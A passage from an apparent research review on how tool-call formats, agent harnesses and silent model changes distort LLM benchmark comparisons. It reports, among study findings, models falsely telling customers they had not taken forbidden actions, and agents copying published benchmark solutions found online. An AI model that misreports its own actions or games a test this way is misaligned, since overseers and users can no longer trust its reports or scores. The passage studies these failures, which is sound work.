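JSON also uses many tokens on quotation marks and brackets. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, tested two more compact notations, TOON and TRON, on five configurations of open models and four benchmarks. For all three notations, they put the tool descriptions in the prompt as text and parsed the replies themselves, because native interfaces accept only JSON. When only the tool descriptions and tool results were in TOON, Mistral Small's score fell from 89% to 53% on part of BFCL but rose by 13 points on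 another benchmark. When the models also had to write their calls in TOON or TRON, accuracy on tasks with several simultaneous calls fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation.

Moving away from JSON helped every model in the first study and most models in the second, but usually hurt in the third. Familiarity could explain much of this, because models are trained on a great deal of English and Python and very little TOON. The tasks also differ. A parser is unlikely to misread "yes", but it can fail in many ways on several calls with arguments. The baselines differ too, since Kutschka and Geiger's JSON was text in a prompt and not a native call. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano appear in both of the first two studies, and GPT-5 gained similar amounts in each (about 6 points with plain words and 4.6 with code). Nobody has run all these formats on the same models and tasks, so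 we cannot say how much of the disagreement comes from each source.

### A valid call can still be wrong

Constrained decoding guarantees that software can read a call. It does not guarantee that the model chose the right function or the right values. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the two separately on BFCL, with and without enforcing the schema:

| Model | Valid, not enforced | Valid, enforced | Correct, not enforced | Correct, enforced |
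|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

For Qwen3-8B, enforcement made another 15.5% of the calls valid but only another 5.5% correct. According to Verma, it rescued calls that were already right in substance, though the published results do not track individual items to confirm this. Llama and Mistral had no such calls to rescue. A study of Qwen3-8B alone could therefore report a real gain from enforcement that would not generalise to the other two models.

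Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how often they refrain from calling a function when none suits the request. Llama correctly made no call in 79% of such cases and Mistral in only 46%. Verma had to leave out a fourth model because the parser could not read the model's call format. That model's measured accuracy was 10.5%, yet it appeared to refrain correctly 97.5% of the time, since an unreadable call looks the same as no call. Researchers who report only one of these numbers could mistake the parsing fault for poor function calling or for good judgement about when not to call.

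Enforcement can also make answers worse. On school mathematics problems, Verma compared asking for an answer in JSON with forcing the model to produce JSON. Forcing lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and by 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. If researchers use strict mode for method A and free text for method B, they may therefore be measuring this loss of accuracy as well as the effect of the method.

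### Renamed tools and changing tool lists

Small models sometimes call a plausible function that is not in the schema. To reduce these errors, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, renamed the tools to suit the model. They showed the model a tool's description, asked it 32 times for a name, and chose the suggestion with the most close variants among the others. On four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, errors from invented names fell by 80%. The largest gain was 17 points, for Llama 3.2 3B on recognising that no available tool was suitable, but Qwen2.5-3B got 2.5 points worse at choosing several tools together.

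This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that meaningless names hurt only one of their smaller models. It also complicates comparisons of small models, because Lee and colleagues' method gives each model its own set of names, and a schema tuned for one model may put another at a disadvantage.

Schemas also change after a study ends, as developers edit descriptions and add tools. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) imitated such changes in 300 dialogues with Qwen3.5-9B. Adding one similar-looking tool to the list lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all the changes together (5.0). Outdated examples in the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points, and renaming or reordering arguments by 0.7, but these are differences of four and two dialogues and could easily be noise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the changes themselves,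 but compared them with 11 real entries in the change logs of Notion and Stripe, of which six matched directly and three were close.

They also tested a method for repairing calls, in which software checks each call and gives the model a list of its errors. On 200 BFCL items with altered tools, repair had these effects:

| Model | Without repair | With repair | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.0% | 80.5% | +22.5 points |
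| Qwen3.5-35B | 63.5% | 84.5% | +21.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.5% | 66.5% | +3.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 86.0% | +2.0 points |

GPT-4o mini had lost only 2.5 points to the altered tools, so the repair method could recover little. Llama 4 Scout had plenty of room to improve, but it often left out the tool's name, so the software could not tell which call to repair. The method thus depends on the Qwen models' tendency to include the tool's name, which has nothing to do with repairing errors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also had to replace tool names that OpenAI's format did not accept before they could include GPT-4o mini.

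### How a schema can create a false method effect

Suppose planning makes no difference in the 40-task example, and the model chooses the right calls for 28 tasks with either method. The researchers run method A through the provider's native calls, but method B is an older design in which the model writes its calls as text for the researchers' parser to read. The developer trained the model on the native syntax, so in six of the 28 tasks under B, the model uses that syntax by mistake and the parser rejects the call. A passes 28 tasks and B passes 22, which gives A the same 15-point lead as in the original study.

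If the researchers had run both methods in both formats, they would have found this:

| | Native calls | Parsed text |
|---|---|---|
| A (plan first) | 70% | 55% |
| B (call at once) | 70% | 55% |

They ran only the top left and bottom right cells. With P for the pass rate, the difference between those cells splits into two parts:

P(A, native) − P(B, text) = [P(A, native) − P(B, native)] + [P(B, native) − P(B, text)]

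The first bracket is the method effect under native calls, which is zero here. The second is the effect of the format on B, which is 15 points. More tasks and reruns would estimate the sum of these effects more precisely, but would not separate them. The error can also favour the text format, as it might have for a model like Kimi K2, which did far better with plain words than with native calls.

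The researchers should run both methods under the native schema and at least one equivalent. They can verify the second schema as Liu and colleagues did, by writing down the correct calls for every task, expressing them in the new schema, running them and checking that the calendar ends up in the same state. Any function names in A's prompt have to change too. The rest of the harness, including its retry rules, should stay the same.

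A second schema is more informative if it is a realistic redesign, such as one that groups a few related functions. Reordering the arguments rarely affects anything, and a rewrite that the model cannot use at all pushes both methods' scores towards zero, which hides any difference between them. The researchers should pilot the redesign on real tasks, because models that succeed with single calls can still fail whole tasks. Six of the seven older models that Liu and colleagues tested followed the schema-discovery procedure on at least 67% of isolated instructions, but passed only 3% to 29% of the tasks that used it.

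With both sets of results, the researchers can subtract B's score from A's on each task under each schema and compare the two differences. If A leads by 15 points under one schema and 12 under the other, the lead probably does not come from the native format. But with 40 tasks, they could detect only a large dependence on the schema, as with differences between models. Counting unreadable calls, wrong functions and wrong arguments separately for each method also helps. In the false comparison above, the researchers could have spotted the problem without a second schema if they had counted six unreadable calls for B and none for A.

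Sometimes the format is the method being tested, as in the comparison of code with JSON, so researchers cannot hold it constant. They can still vary how the functions are grouped and named, and score the outputs again after fixing purely mechanical faults. For the three OpenAI models that wrote "\n" for a line break, the second score would show whether they chose the wrong calls or chose the right ones but wrote them in a form Python could not run.

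## How far do results depend on the software around the model?

The researchers in the 40-task example ran both methods in one harness, the *h* in τ(A, B; m, s, h). The harness's rules for context, retries and stopping may also favour one method.

### What a harness does during a task

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide the work of a harness into six jobs. For a request to move a meeting to the first free hour on Friday, they might look like this:

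| Job | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Turn the calendar's reply into text, perhaps shortening a long list of events |
| Context | Select the instructions, tool descriptions and earlier steps for the model's next input |
| Action | Convert the model's request into a real change in the calendar |
| Update | Save a record of what has happened so far |
| Control | Call the model again, retry after an error, or stop |
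| Governance | Enforce permissions and budgets, and hand over the final result |

In their notation, the harness builds the input *c* at step *t* from the goal *g*, the observations so far and a stored memory μ, and the model *M* then produces an output *y*:

c_t = Context_h(g, o_≤t, μ_t),  y_t ~ M(· | c_t)

The model receives only *c*, and its output has no effect until the harness acts on it. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together.

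Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, describe a case in which a time limit on commands decided whether the model passed. Kimi K3 had to edit an image with the graphics program GIMP. In two harnesses, it left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP kept waiting for input. One harness, openJiuwen, limited each command to 300 seconds and reported the timeout to the model. Kimi then identified the missing command, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed after 11 minutes. The other harness, PI, had no default limit, so Kimi received no further message and failed when the task's 40 minutes ran out.

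### The case that harnesses matter more than models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026) that on long tasks, the harness (the software around the model) often affects scores more than the choice among similarly capable models does. In one of their main examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro with SEAL, a standardised harness, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. This 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in SEAL.

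Both figures come from a leaderboard page that the company Morph published in March 2026. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report no reruns or confidence intervals for them. The two harnesses also differ in tools, context handling and the environment where commands run, so the 9.5-point difference cannot be attributed to any one feature.

They cite the same page for a reversal in which a search tool moved MiniMax 2.5 past Claude Opus 4.6. But they also report that the tool added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models had the tool, gains this similar could have reversed a lead of at most about 0.1 points.

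Other gaps between harnesses are much larger. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness for software repair, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 percentage points lower in the general-purpose harness, so these figures show no interaction between model and harness.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also did a controlled experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each combination twice. Their minimal harness kept the whole history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried some failures. The full harness added self-checks and a way to return to an earlier state.

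| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance of a model's scores across harnesses averaged 18.5, and the variance of a harness's scores across models averaged 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of models and harnesses. The three models had almost equal scores on a public leaderboard, while the harnesses were designed to range from bare to elaborate.

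Both variances also include the interaction between harness and model. Separating the components gives 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction, some of which is noise. Every model improved with each better harness, so a study of any one model would have ranked the three harnesses correctly for the other two. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six reversals in the ranking of models, out of nine possible. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt in 200.

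### Harnesses that people already use

In October 2026, two studies crossed several models with existing harnesses. Li and colleagues tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added Claude in Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex. These are the results for two of the models on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
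|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 points |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 points |

Switching from OpenHands to PI raised GPT's score by 11 points and lowered Claude's by 27, so the two effects differ by 38 points. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, but even if the four scores varied independently, the standard error of this difference would be about 12 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although this is the most extreme contrast in the table. Claude's lead in OpenHands is much less certain because it is only five tasks, with a standard error of about 9 points.

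The best harness also varied by benchmark for four of the five models, while Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. Models did not always score highest in their own developer's harness. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench it scored 7.9 points lower there than in OpenHands. GPT never scored highest in Codex.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran every task four times. One of their benchmarks consists of the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that should take an experienced developer at least an hour. Two of their harnesses, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex CLI, compared as follows:

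| Model | OpenCode | Codex CLI | OpenCode's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.9% | 10.6% | +38.3 points |
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 30.6% | +32.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 32.2% | 36.1% | −3.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22.2% | 26.7% | −4.4 points |

Many of the failures behind the large gaps were runs that crashed or ended without a usable repair. In Codex CLI, only 39% of Kimi's runs and 71% of MiniMax's ended properly, compared with 95% for both in OpenCode. DeepSeek and Qwen ended at least 98% of their Codex CLI runs properly. Broken runs explain only part of the gap, because even among runs that ended properly, Kimi solved at most 27% of the tasks in Codex CLI and at least 46% in OpenCode.

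The same study provides some evidence that a harness chosen using some models can also work well with another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues scored each harness by how close it came to the best one for a given model, averaged over six benchmarks. They then chose a harness using two models and tested it on a third, repeating this with each of the three models held out. They chose OpenCode each time. It was the best harness for two of the held-out models and 2.7 points below the best on a 100-point scale for the other. Three models are too few to show that such a choice usually works.

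### Running the same harness again

Liu and Han asked how much of the difference between harnesses would also appear between two runs of the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small harness whose only tool is a command line. They also reran every model with nothing changed. The agents' only internet access was the connection to the model.

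No harness led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the seventh. Averaged over the models, the largest difference between two harnesses was 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 4.7. The largest lead in the first round of runs was five tasks, with HY4-Preview. When Liu and Han repeated the runs with that model, each harness passed 24 tasks.

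They also counted how many individual tasks changed between pass and fail. At the median, a rerun changed 13% of outcomes, swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. The harness could still have an effect despite the equal rates, because a rerun might turn three passes into failures and three failures into passes, while a harness swap turns six failures into passes. But when one harness passed a task that another failed, it rarely did so again in the second run. With the two Qwen models, pairs of harnesses disagreed in both runs on 12 tasks, and the same harness passed both times on only five.

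The larger set of 445 tasks gave tighter limits on the difference between harnesses. In eight of the 12 comparisons (three pairs of harnesses for each of four models), the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code's instructions and tool definitions use about 20 times as many tokens.

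The exceptions mostly involved OpenCode. Its lead over mini-SWE-agent depended on the model in both sets of tasks:

| Model | 45 hardest tasks | 445 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −3.3 points | −9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +14.4 points | +1.8 points |

The two largest differences are clearly distinguishable from zero, while the other two are less certain. OpenCode also trailed Claude Code by 7.9 points with Qwen on the larger set. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent differed significantly across the four models on that set (p < 0.001).

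Part of Qwen's loss may come from how the tools handle long responses. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On the larger set, 34 of Qwen's runs in OpenCode ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit for the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This increase is consistent with the explanation but not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

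The harness's effect on cost also depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a task cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ partly because they compared different ranges of harnesses and models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately built a weak harness and chose three nearly equal models, so the harness was bound to account for most of the variation. Liu and Han chose three established harnesses, and their models ranged from about 10 to 38 passes on the 45 hardest tasks, so changing the model unsurprisingly mattered more in their study.

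Limits on time, steps and text can also enlarge a difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task, and runs in their minimal harness often used them all up. Liu and Han allowed 300. When they recalculated the first DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run as if every task had a tight limit on output, the almost equal pass rates separated:

| Harness | No output limit | Tight output limit |
|---|---|---|
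| Claude Code | 82.7% | 53.5% |
| OpenCode | 82.9% | 49.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 82.7% | 33.7% |

They made this calculation from finished runs, and the model might have written less if it had been told about the limit. Still, the calculation shows how researchers could find either no difference or a 20-point difference between the same harnesses.

The quality of the *adapter*, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark, can also produce apparent effects. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. If the researchers had used a minimal adapter only for this harness, they would have mistaken their own incomplete work for a weakness in the harness. Li and colleagues assembled their openJiuwen agent themselves and, on two benchmarks, reminded it of the remaining time. Some of its advantage might come from that reminder.

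Permissions can have a similar effect. In early runs with internet access, which Liu and Han discarded, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published solution in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96% of those attempts, compared with 71% of the attempts in which they never went online. Claude models looked up the solution in only 4 of 445 attempts. Adding web access to a harness could therefore appear to improve DeepSeek and Qwen but not Claude, when they had only copied the answer more often.

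Many published comparisons rest on single runs, and repeated runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. That variation could explain a small lead, but not Kimi's 38-point gap between OpenCode and Codex CLI, which is an average over four runs. The studies suggest that established harnesses with generous limits usually differ by a few points at most, but that particular pairings of model and harness can raise or lower scores substantially.

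### Why a gain on one model may disappear on the next

As with prompting methods, the benefit of a harness feature depends on how often a model needs it. Suppose a new harness explains each malformed function call to the model, which turns half of the affected tasks from failures into successes, but its longer instructions cause failures on another 2% of tasks. A model that writes malformed calls on 20% of tasks gains 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 percentage points, while one that does so on 2% of tasks loses 1 point.

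The failures that Li and colleagues traced depended on both the model and the software around it. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors. It stopped 55 runs this way, 48 of them after Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. Kimi avoided this problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. PI's lack of a time limit hurt Kimi but mattered less for GPT-6 Astra, which set its own limits on more than half of its commands. Someone who tested PI only with GPT-6 Astra could easily conclude that time limits are unnecessary.

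The effect of a method can depend on the harness in the same way. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with and without *thinking*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, twice each on the 45 hardest tasks:

| Harness | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | +11.1 points |
| Claude Code | −2.2 points |
| OpenCode | −3.4 points |

In mini-SWE-agent alone, thinking looks like a clear improvement (p = 0.04). The small losses in the other two harnesses could easily be chance, and Liu and Han report no direct test of whether the three effects differ, so this is only weak evidence that the effect depends on the harness. Still, the comparison is close to the one in the 40-task example. Planning first may help by keeping the model from losing track of its steps. If so, it might add little in OpenHands, which already gives the model a task-tracking tool.

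### Harnesses and measured safety

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores depend on the harness. The preregistered study tested six models on four benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, wrongly refusing or accepting requests, and *sycophancy* (the tendency to agree with the user). It compared direct requests with three harnesses. In ReAct, the model could reason and use simple tools over several steps. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first could then revise. In map-reduce, the model split a question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results.

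The table gives the change in the percentage of safe answers, relative to direct requests, based on 60,112 scored responses:

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
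| All models | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Across all models together, scores under ReAct and the multi-agent harness were equivalent to scores from direct requests, within a 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance. Individual models' scores changed much more, especially on the sycophancy questions under map-reduce, where Opus's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the harnesses affected all models equally (p < 10⁻⁹⁴).

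Much of the loss under map-reduce may come from changes to the questions. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, but when the model split a question into parts, it usually dropped the answer options. It then answered the parts as open questions and received the options again only when combining the results. In a separate experiment, switching the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed most safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, though Gringras also had to score the two forms differently. The 7.3-point loss is therefore a real drop in the benchmark score, but weaker evidence that the models became less safe.

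The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The harness can still matter for a given model, because gains on some models offset losses on others. Gringras also estimated a generalisability coefficient, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how dependably a combined safety score distinguishes between models. The estimate was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. The combined score could therefore be useless or fairly good, and Gringras advises against basing release decisions on it.

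Claude Opus 4.6 was both a test subject and the main model used to build the testing software. Without Opus in the analysis, the average loss under map-reduce was still 5.6 points.

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) measured actions instead of answers. Four open models handled requests in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law, such as the right to withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. Each model ran in five harnesses on 156 cases. Software checked the log of executed actions and counted a case as correct if the model took every required action and no forbidden ones.

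On average, the harnesses differed by only 4.8 points, from 87.3% to 92.1% correct. The range was 11.5 points for Qwen3.8-flash-next but 1.9 for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, where the harness had no detectable effect. Replacing the full rulebook with a search function lowered Qwen's score from 89.7% to 82.1% but raised that of the older DeepSeek-V4-flash from 84.6% to 89.7%. The overall test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, which Huyut calls "suggestive rather than conclusive". The evidence is also limited because the 156 cases are only 39 situations in four versions each.

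One harness had a second copy of the model review every action and message before it took effect. This reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing wrongful refusals. But it did not help with the 14-day rule. Both harnesses handled 66.7% of those cases correctly, probably because the reviewer miscounted the days in the same way as the model it checked.

In Huyut's exploratory analysis, the model also falsely told the customer in 26% of violations that it had not taken the forbidden action. Researchers who scored only the conversations would have recorded those cases as correct refusals. If one method or harness made such denials more common, it would appear safer than it was.

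## Does a named model stay the same over time?

The researchers in the 40-task example control their tasks, prompts and harness, but the model runs on a provider's computers. If they repeat the comparison in six months under the same model name, they may get a different model or a different service. A *pinned identifier*, which specifies one fixed release, prevents only some of these changes:

| Change | Example | Does a pinned identifier prevent it? |
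|---|---|---|
| New weights under an alias | In 2023, "GPT-4" covered a March and a June release | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| New default settings or system prompt | Modified instructions reached users of Grok on X three times in 2025 | No |
| Lower numerical precision | A provider runs an 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model | Not reliably |
| A different host for an open model | A gateway sends the request to another company | No, unless the request also names the host |
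| Retirement | The provider stops serving the version | No |

An *alias* is a name that a provider moves from one release to the next. After the switch, the same code reaches a model with new *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. A pinned identifier such as gpt-4-0613 should prevent this, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that users have no practical way to check. Researchers can usually choose settings such as temperature, but they cannot see any instructions that the provider adds.

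*Quantisation* means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory and money. A company that hosts an open model can quantise it without changing the model's name. The operators of the French government's public site for comparing models, described in *compar:IA* (2026), try to avoid heavily quantised copies but cannot always tell which precision a host uses.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

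The best-known study of changes behind a name concerns models that are now obsolete. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. They asked with and without an instruction to think step by step, a method known as *chain-of-thought* prompting:

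| Model | Version | Without steps | With steps | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 points |
| GPT-4 | June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 | June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 points |

A researcher who tested GPT-4 in March would have recommended the instruction, but one who ran the same test in June would have found it useless. For GPT-3.5, the conclusions would have been reversed. The June version of GPT-4 mostly ignored the instruction, and its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. On a second arithmetic task, the instruction's benefit for GPT-4 fell from 56.6 points to 3.2.

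GPT-4 also seemed to get much worse at programming. In March, 52% of its answers to 50 programming problems ran and passed the tests without editing, but in June only 10% did.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that these tests exaggerated the decline. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed when software ran the whole response. A later analysis by Chen and colleagues supports them. After the extra text was removed, the March version of GPT-4 scored 52% and the June version scored 70%.

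The first version of the study had also used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". A test containing only primes makes that change look like a collapse in mathematical ability.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the results above come from this revised test. The March version still did much better, but probably because these composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. A model can immediately recognise an even number as composite without being able to check a harder number.

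Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its *behaviour*, what it does with a particular prompt. Developers regularly adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, a relatively cheap later stage of training. A lower score with one prompt and one scoring rule shows that behaviour has changed. To show that the model has lost a capability, researchers would also need to try other prompts and more tolerant scoring. Likewise, the loss of the 24-point benefit shows that GPT-4 had stopped following the instruction, but not that writing out steps had stopped being useful.

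Formatting changes could also make a model seem better. In a question-answering agent, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for a later version, partly because the harness could not parse many of the March version's answers. A team whose software depends on a particular format will notice a formatting change whether or not the model's capability has changed.

Evertz and colleagues found a similar shift more recently when they rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful posts, whose inventors had specified the model only as "GPT-4", and ran it on three releases from the GPT-4 series. The method caught 82% of hateful posts with gpt-4-0613 but only 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview, and its overall accuracy fell from 89% to 77%. With GPT-4.1, it caught 62%. The newer releases applied a stricter definition of hate. In one example, GPT-4.1 identified the insults in a post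 but classified it as toxic rather than hateful. Evertz and colleagues think a better-adapted prompt could probably correct this.

They also tested how well models resist prompts designed to make them break their instructions. Resistance varied between releases with the same product name, between levels of quantisation, and between programs for running the same open model. Models at the lowest precision were often easier to manipulate.

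### Upgrades that help some items and harm others

Average scores can hide much of what changes between model versions. Xu and Wu (2026) measured this in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In July and August 2026, they ran 900 items 50 times on each model, changing only the model identifier, and collected 135,000 responses. The items were 500 questions from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and 300 from IFBench (following exact instructions).

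Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably better or worse after an upgrade only if its pass rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and Fisher's exact test on the 50 results from each version was significant. Because they tested many items, they used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. They classed an item as practically equivalent if the 95% interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and the remaining items as inconclusive.

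| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
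| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains items that got reliably better and items that got reliably worse. Even where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of items got worse. If 12% to 24% of the 40 tasks in the planning comparison changed this much, that would be five to ten tasks. This would be enough to alter a lead of six if they included tasks on which the two methods differ.

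To check whether chance could produce these results, Xu and Wu pooled each item's 100 results from two versions, divided them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the classification. They did this 1,000 times for each row of the table. In at least 95% of the repetitions, no item qualified as reliably changed, so random variation between answers is unlikely to explain the results. A change in the service still could, because Xu and Wu tested the models one after another.

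The 50 repetitions were essential because, with one answer per version, the test could not have detected any of the 457 reliable changes. Xu and Wu also drew one stored answer per version at random and found 175 cases where a right answer became a wrong one. The later version was reliably worse on the item in only 87 of these cases, and it was reliably better in eight.

The 3.9-point fall on IFBench under strict scoring came almost entirely from formatting. The benchmark's official software also has a loose mode that ignores some surface differences, and there the fall was only 0.04 points. The full fall would affect a program that needs the exact format, but a human reader might hardly notice it. The fall could also distort a comparison of methods. If an alias switched from GPT-5.5 to Sol between the runs of two equally good methods, strict scoring would give the method that ran first a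 lead of about 4 points.

### When a benchmark stops separating methods

Xu and Wu could study these changes only on items that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. They therefore screened eleven benchmarks by having each model attempt 30 random items from each benchmark ten times. They called an item informative if at least one model passed it between 10% and 90% of the time. Only 27% of the items in GPQA Diamond and IFEval were informative, and 7% in MMLU-Pro. In the three benchmarks they chose, the shares ranged from 43% to 70%.

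An item that a model always passes with both methods adds nothing to the method effect, and neither does one that it always fails. Suppose that the planning example's 15-point effect and 35% rate of disagreement hold for informative items, and that planning makes no difference elsewhere. Researchers then need the same 122 informative items for 80% power, and the total depends on how many items are informative:

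| Informative items | Items needed in total | Method effect on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 122 | 15 points |
| 27% | about 460 | 4 points |
| 7% | about 1,800 | 1 point |

A benchmark can become less able to distinguish between methods as models improve, even if its items stay the same. A 1-point difference on an old benchmark may mean that the methods are almost equally good, or that few items are left on which they could differ.

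The screening percentages are rough. The 7% for MMLU-Pro is two items out of 30, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 21%. Xu and Wu also used only one prompting method per benchmark. A better method might solve an item that a model always fails with a plain prompt, so an item uninformative for comparing versions may still help compare methods.

### Silent changes to a pinned model

To find out how often services change without notice, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 *endpoints* (models as served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers looked for a lasting shift in their averages. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. Most of the endpoints belonged to companies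 that host open models, so this does not show that closed models change less.

At six of the ten providers, the rate was between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random about once a year, a one-week study would have a 2% chance of including a change, but a replication a year later would have a 63% chance of running on a changed service. Many of these changes may not affect benchmark scores, since the test can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

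Some silent changes make a model worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone found them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

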